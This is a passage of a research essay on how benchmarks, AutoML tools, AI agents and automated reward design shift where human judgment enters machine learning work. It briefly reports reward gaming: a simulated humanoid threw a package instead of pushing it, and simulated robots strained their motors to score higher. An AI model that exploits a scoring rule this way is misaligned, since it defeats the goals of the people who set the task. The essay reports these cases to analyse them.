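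Dehghani and colleagues also describe how familiar benchmarks become compulsory. Reviewers ask why a paper left one out, so authors include it whether or not it suits their method. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involve comparing two or more pieces of text, which favors models that process the pieces together. *Position* (2026) argues that the field should judge papers by their ideas and by experiments tailored to them, rather than by small gains on a leaderboard. It cites this earlier work as evidence, so its contribution is more a proposal than a new finding.

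### How benchmarks shaped deep learning

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmarks influenced what kind of AI people built. They interviewed 45 researchers and officials, searched archives, and analyzed 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018.

According to one account, the US defense research agency DARPA paid for AI research for decades without a clear way to assess it. Some of its program managers lacked the expertise to judge the work and relied partly on the speakers' "body language, perspiration, and nervousness." In 1985 a manager named Allen Sears proposed a competition in which the program with the highest accuracy on unseen data would win the grant. The first competition, in 1987, was on speech recognition. A statistical model narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules and won decisively the next year.

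The new method settled disputes that years of argument had not, but it rewarded only predictive accuracy. At first this did little to reduce the variety of methods, because computers were slow and several types of model were about equally accurate. Then in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition by more than 10 percentage points. Larger networks trained on more data kept scoring higher, and the safest way to get published was to make a small improvement to the current best network. Papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013 on, while work on other methods stayed roughly level. Researchers had often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded models that learned from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced those plots.

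The publication counts fit this account, but they would look much the same if researchers had moved to a better method. The argument that benchmarks helped cause the narrowing rests mainly on the interviews, and nobody can test how the field would have developed in the 2010s without ImageNet. Koch and Peterson also credit graphics processors, large datasets and technology companies' money. The usual score in architecture search, accuracy on a standard image dataset, came from a choice that funders and dataset builders had made long before.

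### The case for a public judgment

Shared benchmarks also replaced many private judgments with one that anybody can check. Before 1987, linguists had dismissed statistical models of speech as "dumb engineering", according to one of the people who built the winning speech recognizer. Its win in a public test overrode their judgment. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson describes a similar change for neural networks, which carried a stigma until they won on a benchmark that everyone understood. He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without that benchmark.

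Statisticians had reason to expect public benchmarks to fail. If thousands of teams see their scores on the same test and adjust their models, they may fit the test rather than the problem. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* observes that the field put its test data on the internet instead of locking it away, and that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Dehghani and colleagues, although critical of benchmarks, cite several studies that found less of this overfitting than the theory allows, including a study of Kaggle competitions that found no significant overfitting.

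Because a benchmark is public, researchers can also check and correct it, which they could not do with a program manager's impression of a nervous speaker. They have found wrong labels on about 6% of ImageNet's validation images, and fixing such errors changes the ranking of closely matched models.

This is a good argument for benchmarks over private opinion, and it also explains how they save expert time. Someone still has to choose the benchmark, though. Anyone can verify that a network scores 97% on CIFAR-10, but a hospital can't learn from that score whether CIFAR-10 is a sensible test for software that reads X-rays. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that scientists now use benchmarks to support claims the benchmarks' designers never had in mind. Someone also has to judge whether those claims follow from the benchmark results.

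### Programs that build and rate benchmarks

A program can do some of the work of building a benchmark. For example, Gaspard's random games had no human designer, and a language model can write thousands of exam questions.

Producing the items is the easier part. Gaspard still had to decide which games to keep. If a language model writes both the questions and the answers, its errors end up in the answer key, and a better model may lose points for correct answers. This problem is smaller when software can check an answer independently, as with the circle-packing task that Gideoni and colleagues used. For research agents, people have mostly supplied the test themselves, as AlphaEvolve's users do, or reused an existing one, such as a machine learning competition.

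Benchmarks also *saturate* when most good systems score near the top. Then someone has to decide what a harder test should measure. Dehghani and colleagues give the example of SQuAD, a reading test that got a second version after models matched people on the first. Circle packing may be close to saturation, since ShinkaEvolve with expert hints matched its best earlier packing every time. The task can distinguish a stronger system from ShinkaEvolve only if that system finds a better packing.

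Even the choice between benchmarks can become a formula. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) rates language model benchmarks by combining three component scores into one. Its published figures fit a weighted average with weights of about 0.33, 0.36 and 0.32. MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, gets 0.250, and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, gets 0.244. If the first component counted for half and the other two for a quarter each, PIQA would get 0.309 and MMLU 0.272. The choice of weights therefore determines which benchmark ranks higher, as the choice of exponent in MnasNet determines which network does.

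## Studies of how people use automated design at work

People who build models for an employer usually start without the data and scoring rule that a benchmark provides. Studies of their work can therefore show which choices they still make when they use software designed to automate many of them. Most of these studies cover AutoML tools and date from 2020 to 2023. The newest cover people who give research tasks to AI agents.

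### What AutoML users still did by hand

The most detailed account is *Whither AutoML?* by Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021), who interviewed 16 people for about an hour each between October 2019 and March 2020. All 16 had used AutoML professionally, for tasks such as detecting fraud, scoring credit and predicting how patients respond to drugs. On average they had worked with machine learning for five years, and only two were novices with no formal training in it.

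These people spent about half their time preparing data, and they did roughly 80% of the preparation tasks by hand. This limited how much time a tool could save them. Even if they had spent all of the other half choosing and training models, and a tool had eliminated that work, a project would still have taken about half as long as before.

Several participants also narrowed the search space themselves. A neuroscientist gave the tool a list of models to try. A researcher who built logo detectors said that an unrestricted search could go on for "years and years". In both cases human knowledge mostly reduced computation. A biomedical researcher whose tool had produced a very complicated solution to one problem restricted the tool to elastic net, a simple form of linear regression, and got a better model.

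The strongest reason for keeping a person involved was *leakage*, when training data contain information that gives away the answer but won't be available when the model is in use. Suppose the records used to train a pneumonia model show which patients later received antibiotics. The model could score very well using that column alone, and testing it on held-back data wouldn't reveal the problem, because those data contain the same column. A data scientist at a travel company told Xin and colleagues that the tool detected a leak only if a column had a 99.99% correlation with the answer, so the participant structured the data by hand before the search.

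Five participants built models manually to check the tool's results, and six returned to manual work for projects where a failure would be serious and they had to justify the design. The logo researcher gave the tool top marks for transparency because it logged every step and displayed every architecture, but still didn't trust its networks. This participant said that without hands-on experience, you can't "put your signature on the models". In these projects, people did the design work themselves because they were responsible for the outcome, even when they could see everything the software had done.

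Xin and colleagues concluded from 16 interviews that human developers are "indispensable" and that complete automation is infeasible, but the interviews can't establish either claim. Participants described their manual steps, but for most of these steps, nobody tested whether they improved the models. The researchers recruited nine of the 16 through personal connections. Most participants could have done the whole job by hand, so the study provides little evidence about people who can't. Xin and colleagues also acknowledge that fundamental breakthroughs may one day let tools take over these roles.

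### What the tools took over

The same interviews contain good evidence that the tools removed some human work. Participants rated the gain in efficiency (how much faster they could build models) at 4.1 out of 5 and the gain in effectiveness (how much better the models were) at 3.88. The difference is tiny, three points in total across 16 people. The data scientist at the travel company had reviewed 50 models in the time a team working manually took to review two or three.

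One of the two novices, a supply chain program manager, said that business staff could now use machine learning without "a massive engagement with multiple consultants". The other was the chief technology officer of a small software company. The tool improved this participant's models by a few percentage points but lengthened development, because it offered so many unfamiliar kinds of model that the participant kept stopping to explore them. The participant also still needed an expert to suggest good default settings for complex models.

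Some experts said the tool corrected their own habits. The biomedical researcher called AutoML the "no assumptions approach" because it had found models she would never have tried and that beat her usual choices. The neuroscientist liked that the tool's decisions depended only on the statistical properties of the data, not on which models a person happened to know. But both had restricted their searches by hand, so their tools removed the bias of trying familiar models first only within a set of candidates that still reflected their judgment.

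### How much automation people wanted

In a second interview study, *Fits and Starts*, Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021) spoke to 29 people who did data science work or managed teams that did. Eight actively used AutoML, ten were experimenting with it, and eleven knew about it but neither used it nor planned to. Both researchers worked at Tableau, which sells data visualization software, and they recruited participants through people they already knew.

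The studies found three main uses for automated design: speeding up routine work, building quick prototypes, and letting people without training build models. People often used a prototype to start a discussion. One manager's team would run the default model for a new client before deciding what the client needed. The team then showed the client some trends and used the reaction to decide whether to refine the model or build something else.

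Participants worried most about untrained users. A manager at a retailer compared careless use of AutoML models to "giving a loaded gun to a child" and wanted to restrict AutoML to data scientists. An analyst at a travel company expected people to make "horrific mistakes" without noticing. Neither used AutoML. An active user in telecommunications saw the choice differently: "You can either do good or you can do nothing." Staff with PhDs would build better models, this participant said, but they were nearly always busy with bigger problems. In such cases AutoML produces an additional model, for a problem no expert would have worked on. It therefore doesn't replace an expert's judgment, and perhaps no expert ever checks the model.

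Crisan and Fiore-Gartland also cite an experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues in which people who interacted with a machine learning model became less confident in it, even when their guidance had made it more accurate. This result complicates the logo researcher's view that hands-on work builds justified trust. People's trust in a model is therefore a poor measure of what their involvement contributed.

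Two surveys asked larger groups about specific levels of automation. For *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed staff at one multinational IT company in May 2020. Of the 217 qualified respondents, only 75 finished the survey. Respondents said how much automation they would like at each stage of a project, and most had none in their current work. For *Assessing the Use of AutoML for Data-Driven Software Engineering*, Calefato, Quaranta and colleagues (2023) asked 45 people who had used AutoML, mostly machine learning engineers, how they ran it.

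| Who is in charge | Preferred by IT staff (average across stages) | Used by engineers |
|---|---|---|
| A person does the task or directs the tool | 22% | 49% |
| The system suggests and a person decides | 42% | 27% |
| The system directs and a person can step in | 22% | 20% |
| Full automation | 14% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues concluded that AutoML systems should always keep a person involved. But respondents' preferences are weak evidence of what a project needs, especially since full automation might threaten practitioners' jobs, as Wang and colleagues note. Domain experts and non-technical staff generally wanted more automation than data scientists did. Data scientists may know more about what goes wrong, or they may want to keep work they are good at, and the survey doesn't show which. Respondents agreed more about the start of a project, where those in every role wanted people to keep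 most of the work of finding out what the model was for.

Calefato and colleagues also tested 12 of the tools, and the best did as well as experts at choosing and tuning a model. The task was to tell positive comments from negative or neutral ones in two collections of comments by software developers. On the larger collection, the best tool classified 92% of the comments correctly, the same as two models that researchers had developed for the task. On the other, several tools reached 87%, compared with 86% for the best specialized model.

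People had labeled all of these comments by hand before the test began. The choice of tool made a large difference, and on the larger collection the worst tool got only 58% right. Anyone who relied on that tool alone would have ended up with a poor model, although comparing several tools would have revealed the problem without much expertise. All 45 engineers in the survey used AutoML to train models, but only five used it to prepare data.

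None of these studies can measure how much judgment AutoML removed across the economy, because people who volunteer to talk about a tool tend to be interested in it and skilled enough to have opinions about it. An employee who uploads a spreadsheet, accepts the first model and never thinks about it again has eliminated a lot of judgment, but is unlikely to appear in an interview study.

### Which searched designs came into use

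Companies have little reason to keep a searched design that works worse than a hand-made one, so adoption is evidence that doesn't depend on what people say they want. Lindauer, Hutter and other AutoML researchers report in a 2024 paper, also titled *Position*, that industry routinely searches for networks that fit the limits of particular hardware, and that AutoML packages are downloaded more than 100,000 times a month in total. Their list of successes also includes smaller components, such as data augmentation rules, the Lion optimizer and Swish, a function applied to the output of a network's units.

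Computer vision on mobile phones is the clearest case of adoption. MobileNetV3, which Google released in 2019, came from a search like the one behind MnasNet, followed by a second program that trimmed individual layers. Engineers then redesigned some of the slowest layers by hand. In language models, search has been useful for compression. Nvidia used it to make a smaller, faster version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The search started from a design made by people and, for each layer, could keep the original parts, replace them with ones that need less computation, or remove them.

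Researchers at Google designed the transformer, the architecture behind most modern language models, by hand in 2017. Google later used evolutionary search to look for improvements, which produced the Evolved Transformer (2019) and Primer (2021). Both searches started from the transformer, and neither result replaced it as the standard.

One likely reason is the amount of compute that training takes. Lindauer and colleagues note that researchers who train the largest model their hardware can handle can't do many runs, and they list scaling AutoML to such models as an open problem. A neural network for phones takes little enough compute to train many times, and its goal can be written as a formula for accuracy and speed. But an established design also has advantages unrelated to its quality. Once companies have written their software and tuned their chips for transformers, an alternative found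 by search has to be much better to be worth the switch. The transformer's continued use is therefore weak evidence that people are better at inventing architectures.

AutoML as a whole had also spread less widely than early promises implied. Calefato and colleagues cite one study in which it accounted for less than 2% of the workflows on OpenML, a site where researchers share machine learning experiments, and another in which 20 to 30% of people on machine learning teams had never used it. Lindauer and colleagues partly blame tools that run the whole process at the press of a button. Practitioners often discover what they want from a model only after seeing results, so they need to change the goal along the way.

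### Delegating work to AI agents

AI agents are more flexible than AutoML tools. A person can describe a task in ordinary language, look at the result and ask for something else. An agent can also write the data-cleaning code that many AutoML tools left to people. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published figures on how its staff work with such agents. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and that employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

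Checking agents' work became harder. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff built tools to make the work visible and monitored the agents through those. This resembles the monitoring that Bainbridge described in automated plants, except that one person may now watch many machines at once. Agents therefore make many choices that no person ever looks at, and human judgment has in practice been eliminated from those choices, whether or not anyone decided that it should be.

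Human attention was the bottleneck, according to Wilmers and colleagues. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input. An agent may be waiting for someone to decide what to measure, or just for someone to return and click "approve", so this figure doesn't measure how much the work depends on human judgment. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, which may have made some of the waits longer.

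Changes in hiring are better evidence that judgment was relocated. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers increasingly emphasized autonomy and judgment over technical expertise and implementation, and that junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring. If people learn judgment by doing junior work, the company may eventually have trouble finding people who have it.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). An agent can lead a project that a person chose, so this figure doesn't measure how often Claude also picked the question. All these numbers come from a company that sells the agents, and its staff have unusually easy access to them and are probably unusually skilled at using them. The numbers may indicate where other workplaces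 are heading, but they don't describe a typical one.

### Time saved and time spent checking

Scientists in other fields also report that AI has moved the difficult part of their work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK with data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. These are their own estimates, and the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

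About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years toward later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. AI had apparently made it easier to produce ideas but not to test them.

Checking AI's output also took time. Hall reports that among scientists who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes, which leaves a gain of more than five hours. Checking therefore usually took less expert time than AI saved. The survey relies on scientists' own reports and doesn't show whether they checked enough.

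How hard it is to check a result depends on the field. Software can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but to test a prediction about a protein, someone has to make the protein in a laboratory. Machine learning design is closer to mathematics, because a program can train and score a network entirely on a computer. In an interview in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu said that computational fields can complete the whole research cycle this way but still depend on computing power, good data and good benchmarks. A model designer may therefore spend less time than a biologist running tests, but still has to judge whether the tests measure the right thing.

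Researchers who build AI systems expect checking AI-generated ideas to remain a problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes how to validate such ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

A backlog also forces people to choose what to test first. Codreanu told Gamble that AI could help by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value. Someone would then have to decide how to weigh an easy test of a modest idea against an expensive test of a potentially important one. Choosing those weights would require a judgment about what research is for, much as choosing the exponent in MnasNet's score meant deciding how much speed counted.

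AI already influences which questions people ask. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists looking for a research direction often asked ChatGPT to propose one. Those developing a specific question usually supplied it themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. Scientists followed up on the output after only about a third of their requests, though more often when the task needed more expertise. A lack of follow-up doesn't show that they accepted the output unchecked, since they may have checked it elsewhere or never used it. Liao and colleagues worked with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and studied only scientists who had enrolled in a special plan.

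In Codreanu and colleagues' survey, most scientists said AI had made research agendas broader and more ambitious, but nearly half said it encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work. If they are right, AI can change which research questions people choose, even when people still make the choice. The survey can't confirm this, because nobody knows what those scientists would have worked on without AI.

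## Experiments in automated reward design

A *reward function* scores a reinforcement learning agent's behavior and so determines what the agent learns to do. Writing one is similar to choosing a research question, because both require deciding what is worth pursuing. Since 2023, researchers have had language models write reward functions, and the results test the relocation argument where it is strongest.

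### Why rewards differ from architectures

An architecture is a means to an end. A hospital, for example, doesn't care how many layers its pneumonia model has, so a program can pick whichever number gives the fewest errors. A reward function, however, defines the goal itself or a proxy for it. A program free to pick any reward function could pick one that gives every agent the maximum score, so a search for reward functions needs a separate measure to judge them by.

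A reward also has to help the agent learn. An agent that earns a point only for winning a race may never win one by chance, and so never learn how. Engineers therefore add points for progress, such as staying on the track, but each addition gives the agent another way to score without winning. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the premise that a designer's true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so agents optimize an approximation of it. Agrawal and colleagues use "judgment" to mean the payoff of each action in each state, which is what the designer is trying to put into a formula.

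Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the goal from the teaching signal. A *fitness function* $F$ scores everything an agent does in its lifetime, and the reward $r$ is something to search for:

$$r^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \ \mathbb{E}_{e}\big[F(h(r, e))\big]$$

Here $h(r, e)$ is the history of an agent that learns from reward $r$ in environment $e$. The best reward is the one whose trained agents have the highest average fitness, and it can look quite different from $F$.

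Suppose an animal lives for two steps and starts out thirsty. At each step it can nibble leaves (fitness 0.2), drink (fitness 0) or eat a meal (fitness 1), but it can eat the meal only after drinking. It always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. We keep the rewards for leaves and the meal equal to their fitness, and vary the reward for drinking.

| Reward for drinking | What the animal does | Total fitness |
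|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as fitness) | Nibbles twice | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | Drinks, then eats the meal | 1.0 |
| 2 | Drinks twice | 0 |

Any drinking reward between 0.2 and 1 produces the best life, although drinking has no fitness value of its own. The animal needs the extra reward because it is short-sighted. An animal that planned both steps together would drink first without it, so the best reward depends on the learner as well as the goal.

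Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained a point of fitness for each step on which it wasn't hungry, and it couldn't eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions. Every function that beat the best fitness-only reward penalized thirst, and a small penalty of 0.04 worked best. Rewards that valued water too highly kept the agent from eating often enough.

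So a program discovered the value of water, which a designer would otherwise have had to think of. But the researchers had specified $F$ themselves. Their framework covers how to automate the reward once someone supplies a fitness function, but not where that function comes from.

### How well people write rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, used a version of the same grid to study human designers. In their survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. The reward was four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

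About half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward that was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water, so even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. The best plan under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent collects 0.3 on most steps there and risks losing a point per step if it walks to the food. Like 83% of participants, this one had ranked the states by how good they seemed, while far fewer considered how much reward the agent would accumulate over time.

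Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their rewards to a particular algorithm. They counted a reward as overfitted if another that the participant had tried and abandoned did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a lenient test, since participants tried about four rewards each and an abandoned one could have done better by chance. Stronger evidence comes from a computational experiment in which they trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and changed only the discount factor, which sets how much an agent values later rewards. Kendall's tau between the rankings of the rewards at 0.99 and at 0.8 was 0.07, so a reward's rank at one setting barely predicted its rank at the other.

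Most participants were students. Professionals may do better, but their tasks are also much harder than choosing four numbers. The participants all knew what the agent was supposed to achieve, and their mistakes came in translating that goal into rewards. They did this badly enough to make it a good candidate for automation.

Another response is to keep the human-written reward but stop taking it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that a designer tends to write a reward $\tilde r$ that leads to good behavior in the environment the designer had in mind:

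$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, \mathbb{E}[r^*(\xi) \mid \tilde r]\big)$$

In this formula $r^*$ is the true reward, $\xi$ is the behavior that $\tilde r$ produces in that environment, and $\beta$ measures how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt to grass, but doesn't consider lava. The training map has no lava, so any value for lava would have produced the same behavior there, and the written reward is no evidence of what that value should be. Suppose it could equally well be −10, 0 or 10. The average is 0, so a robot that planned by averages would drive straight through the lava. The researchers' robot planned for the worst case, −10, and went around it.

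This worked reliably when the robot could tell the terrains apart, but less well when it relied on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and sometimes labeled it as the target. The same caution would also keep the robot away from unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. The engineer no longer has to foresee every hazard, but somebody has to specify which rewards are possible, which environment the engineer had in mind, and how cautious the robot should be. Some of those choices could serve many robots, so this approach reduces human judgment as well as relocating it.

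### A language model that writes the reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the writing itself. Their system works in rounds:

1. GPT-4, a language model, gets a short description of the task and the simulator code that lists what the reward can refer to, such as positions and speeds. It writes 16 reward functions as computer code.
2. Software trains a simulated robot with each of them.
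3. A success measure, $F$, scores each trained robot.
4. For the best reward, a program summarizes how $F$ and each component of the reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 uses the summary to write 16 new versions of the best reward.

The researchers tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, from balancing a pole to passing objects between two mechanical hands. They ran it five times per task, with five rounds in each run, so it could try up to 400 rewards on each task. Its rewards matched or beat the human-written ones on 24 tasks (83%), with an average improvement of 52% on a normalized scale.

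This was a serious comparison because the researchers who designed the tasks had written the human rewards. People had also tuned the learning algorithm's settings to work with those rewards, which favored the human side. But Eureka could test hundreds of rewards against the measure that decided the comparison, and people had probably tested far fewer. When Eureka started from a human-written reward, it did better than either the person or Eureka alone. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them, which fits what Booth and colleagues observed.

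Somebody had to write $F$ for every task. The last column below is an interpretation of what each measure ignores.

| Task | Success measure | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Make a humanoid run as fast as possible | Distance gained at each step | Whether the gait is safe or natural |
| Open a cabinet | Position of the cabinet's moving part beyond 0.39 | How roughly the robot pulls |
| Pour water from a kettle into a bucket | Spout within 0.05 of the bucket | Whether any water comes out |

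In Eureka, GPT-4 chooses the reward components and their weights in place of an engineer. This eliminated a human judgment without requiring a new one, because the benchmarks' creators had already written $F$ to judge the rewards that people wrote. But an engineer who tunes a reward by hand usually watches the robot and notices if it runs strangely. Eureka's standard loop has no such check, so its results depend more on $F$, much as the winning architecture in MnasNet depended on an exponent.

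Ma and colleagues acknowledged that $F$ may not match what people want, and tried bringing a person back into the process. This person watched the humanoid run and described what to correct, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The new runner was somewhat slower, but a large majority of 20 outside viewers preferred it.

The gap between $F$ and the real goal was harder to ignore with physical robots. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) explain in *DrEureka* that a simulated robot can often score higher by straining its motors or moving unnaturally, so the search favors rewards without safety terms. They added a request for stable, smooth motion to the prompt and let GPT-4 decide how much each safety term should count.

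The researchers also automated the choice of how much to vary friction, mass and other physical properties during training, which helps a robot cope with the real world. A program changed one property at a time to find the range in which the robot still succeeded, and GPT-4 chose the training ranges within those limits. On real terrain, the resulting four-legged robot walked 34% faster and 20% farther than one trained with a human-designed reward and ranges. GPT-4 had taken over designing the reward and choosing the ranges, but people still supplied the success measure and had added a short safety instruction.

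### Replacing the success measure

Several later systems try to do without a hand-written $F$. *RDA* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows why that might be useful. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. The humanoid trained with Eureka's reward threw the package there instead. This satisfied the benchmark's success measure, which checked only where the package ended up.

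The Reward Design Agent gives the instruction to GPT-5, which splits it into subtasks, examines videos of each trained robot, and scores every subtask from 0 to 1. The agent keeps the reward with the highest average score, and GPT-5 revises it to fix the failures it found. On 12 tabletop tasks, the agent and Eureka both followed instructions well. On four harder humanoid tasks, the agent followed instructions better than Eureka and succeeded about as often.

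That advantage is probably real, but the test favors the new system. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, judged how well the robots followed instructions, so the search had optimized a score much like the one in the final test. The humanoid benchmark had no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them. The human contribution thus changed from a success threshold to a sentence that says how to do the task as well as where the package should go. Writing that sentence takes less programming, but somebody still has to realize that throwing the package is unacceptable.

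Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, measured how much a little human judgment still added. They wanted a racing agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote several reward functions, software trained agents on the most promising ones, and GPT-4.1 compared the agents in pairs to pick the best. A person then commented on that agent's driving, or, in another version, a language model did. The team ran each version ten times and compared the results with GT Sophy, a superhuman agent trained on a reward function that experts had refined over a long period.

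| Version | Drove cleanly enough | Beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several rewards per round, model comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

If the source of the comments made no difference, a split as lopsided as 10 to 3 in favor of human comments would occur only about once in 650 tries. A few remarks per run therefore mattered a great deal and took very little expert time. However, one researcher wrote all the human comments and may have known how the team would measure clean driving. The models are also old now, and a current one might write equally useful comments.

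GPT-4.1 was better at choosing between agents. It agreed with people familiar with the game 74% of the time, and those people agreed with one another 79% of the time. So a model could nearly replace a person in choosing the better of two drivers, but it still helped to have a person explain what was wrong with the one chosen.

In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025), a language model also writes the success measure. From a description of the robot and its goal, it writes three programs that score the trained agents in different ways, and combines their results by vote. The best of ten runs was comparable to or better than Eureka's best on most of the five tasks. But the average run of either system was worse than the simulator's default reward on every task.

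The user therefore needs to know which run to keep. Cardenoso and Caarls removed human-written measures from the search, but they still used their own, such as average forward speed, to identify the best runs. A user with an unfamiliar task and no such measure would have to trust the model's votes or watch the robots.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) makes the human standard explicit by defining the gap between a robot's behavior and what the user intended. Nobody computes this gap; instead, a video model looks for signs of it during the search. Like *RF-Agent* (2026), *ROOT* keeps a tree of earlier attempts so that it can return to a promising one, but *RF-Agent* uses numerical task scores to guide its search.

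When Sadikoglu and colleagues had a simulated four-legged robot crawl sideways like a crab, two measures ranked their system and an older one, Text2Reward, in opposite order. A video model gave the new system's robot 4.44 out of 5 and Text2Reward's only 2.72. A formula based on which feet touched the ground gave the new system's robot 48% and Text2Reward's 65%, though Text2Reward's score varied widely between evaluations. Somebody has to decide which measure better captures "crab-like". In the study's direct comparisons, people preferred the new system 51 to 63% of the time, depending on the comparison, so at the low end its advantage nearly disappeared.

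### Rewards for language models

No formula measures whether a letter of condolence is tactful, so developers of language models have long learned rewards from human choices. A person sees two answers, $A$ and $B$, and picks the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a number $r$ that predicts such choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

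An answer that scores one point higher than another should be preferred about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well. Christiano and colleagues had shown in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that about 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip without anyone writing a reward.

Learning a reward from human feedback replaces one expert's formula with many small judgments and the instructions given to the people who make them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used about 40 contractors. The contractors agreed with one another roughly 73% of the time, so the reward also depends on whom the company hires.

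The form of the reward is another choice. A single score for each state can't represent a cycle. A walking robot, for example, should alternate between left foot forward and right foot forward, so each position would need a higher score than the other. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) found that agents failed to learn from such scores in a cyclic task, but succeeded when the reward depended on the change from one state to the next.

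In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced many of the human comparisons with written principles. The model first criticizes and rewrites its own harmful answers according to a principle drawn at random from a short list, then trains on the rewritten answers. Next, it produces pairs of answers, and a model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices replace human labels about harm in training the reward model. People still supplied about 135,000 comparisons about helpfulness, while the model supplied about 183,000 about harm.

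Contractors no longer had to label responses for harm, and the important human choice became how to word the principles. Bai and colleagues said they had picked the principles in a fairly ad hoc way. Models trained for too long became preachy or added stock reassurances to their answers, so the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage this. They had to see the results before they knew what the principles should say, and AlphaEvolve's users often had to do the same with their scores.

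A *rubric* is more specific. It lists criteria for a particular question and gives points for each. For a question about a cough, a rubric might give 5 points for advising urgent care if the lips turn blue, 2 for listing common symptoms and 1 for plain language, and subtract 3 for recommending leftover antibiotics. An answer that advises urgent care for blue lips but also recommends leftover antibiotics gets 2 points. A list of common symptoms in plain language gets 3, so it scores higher even though it omits the emergency. If the first criterion were worth 7 points, the answer with the urgent care advice would score higher, 4 to 3.

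Expert rubrics are expensive. For *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical conversations, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors to produce more than 48,000 criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the rubrics and used them for training. The rubrics were better when the model that wrote them could see a reference answer. The model sets the criteria and their weights, but human judgment remains in the choice of questions and in whatever expertise went into the reference answers. AI agents that search for ways to correct alignment failures also depend on a score.

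Companies also write general descriptions of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Such a document can shape a reward function. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI gave a grading model the text of the company's safety rules and used the model's scores as a reward.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Instead, models should obey a ranked set of instructions, the "chain of command", made up of the document's own rules and whatever OpenAI, developers and users legitimately ask for. OpenAI argues that training models to decide which instructions deserve obedience would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

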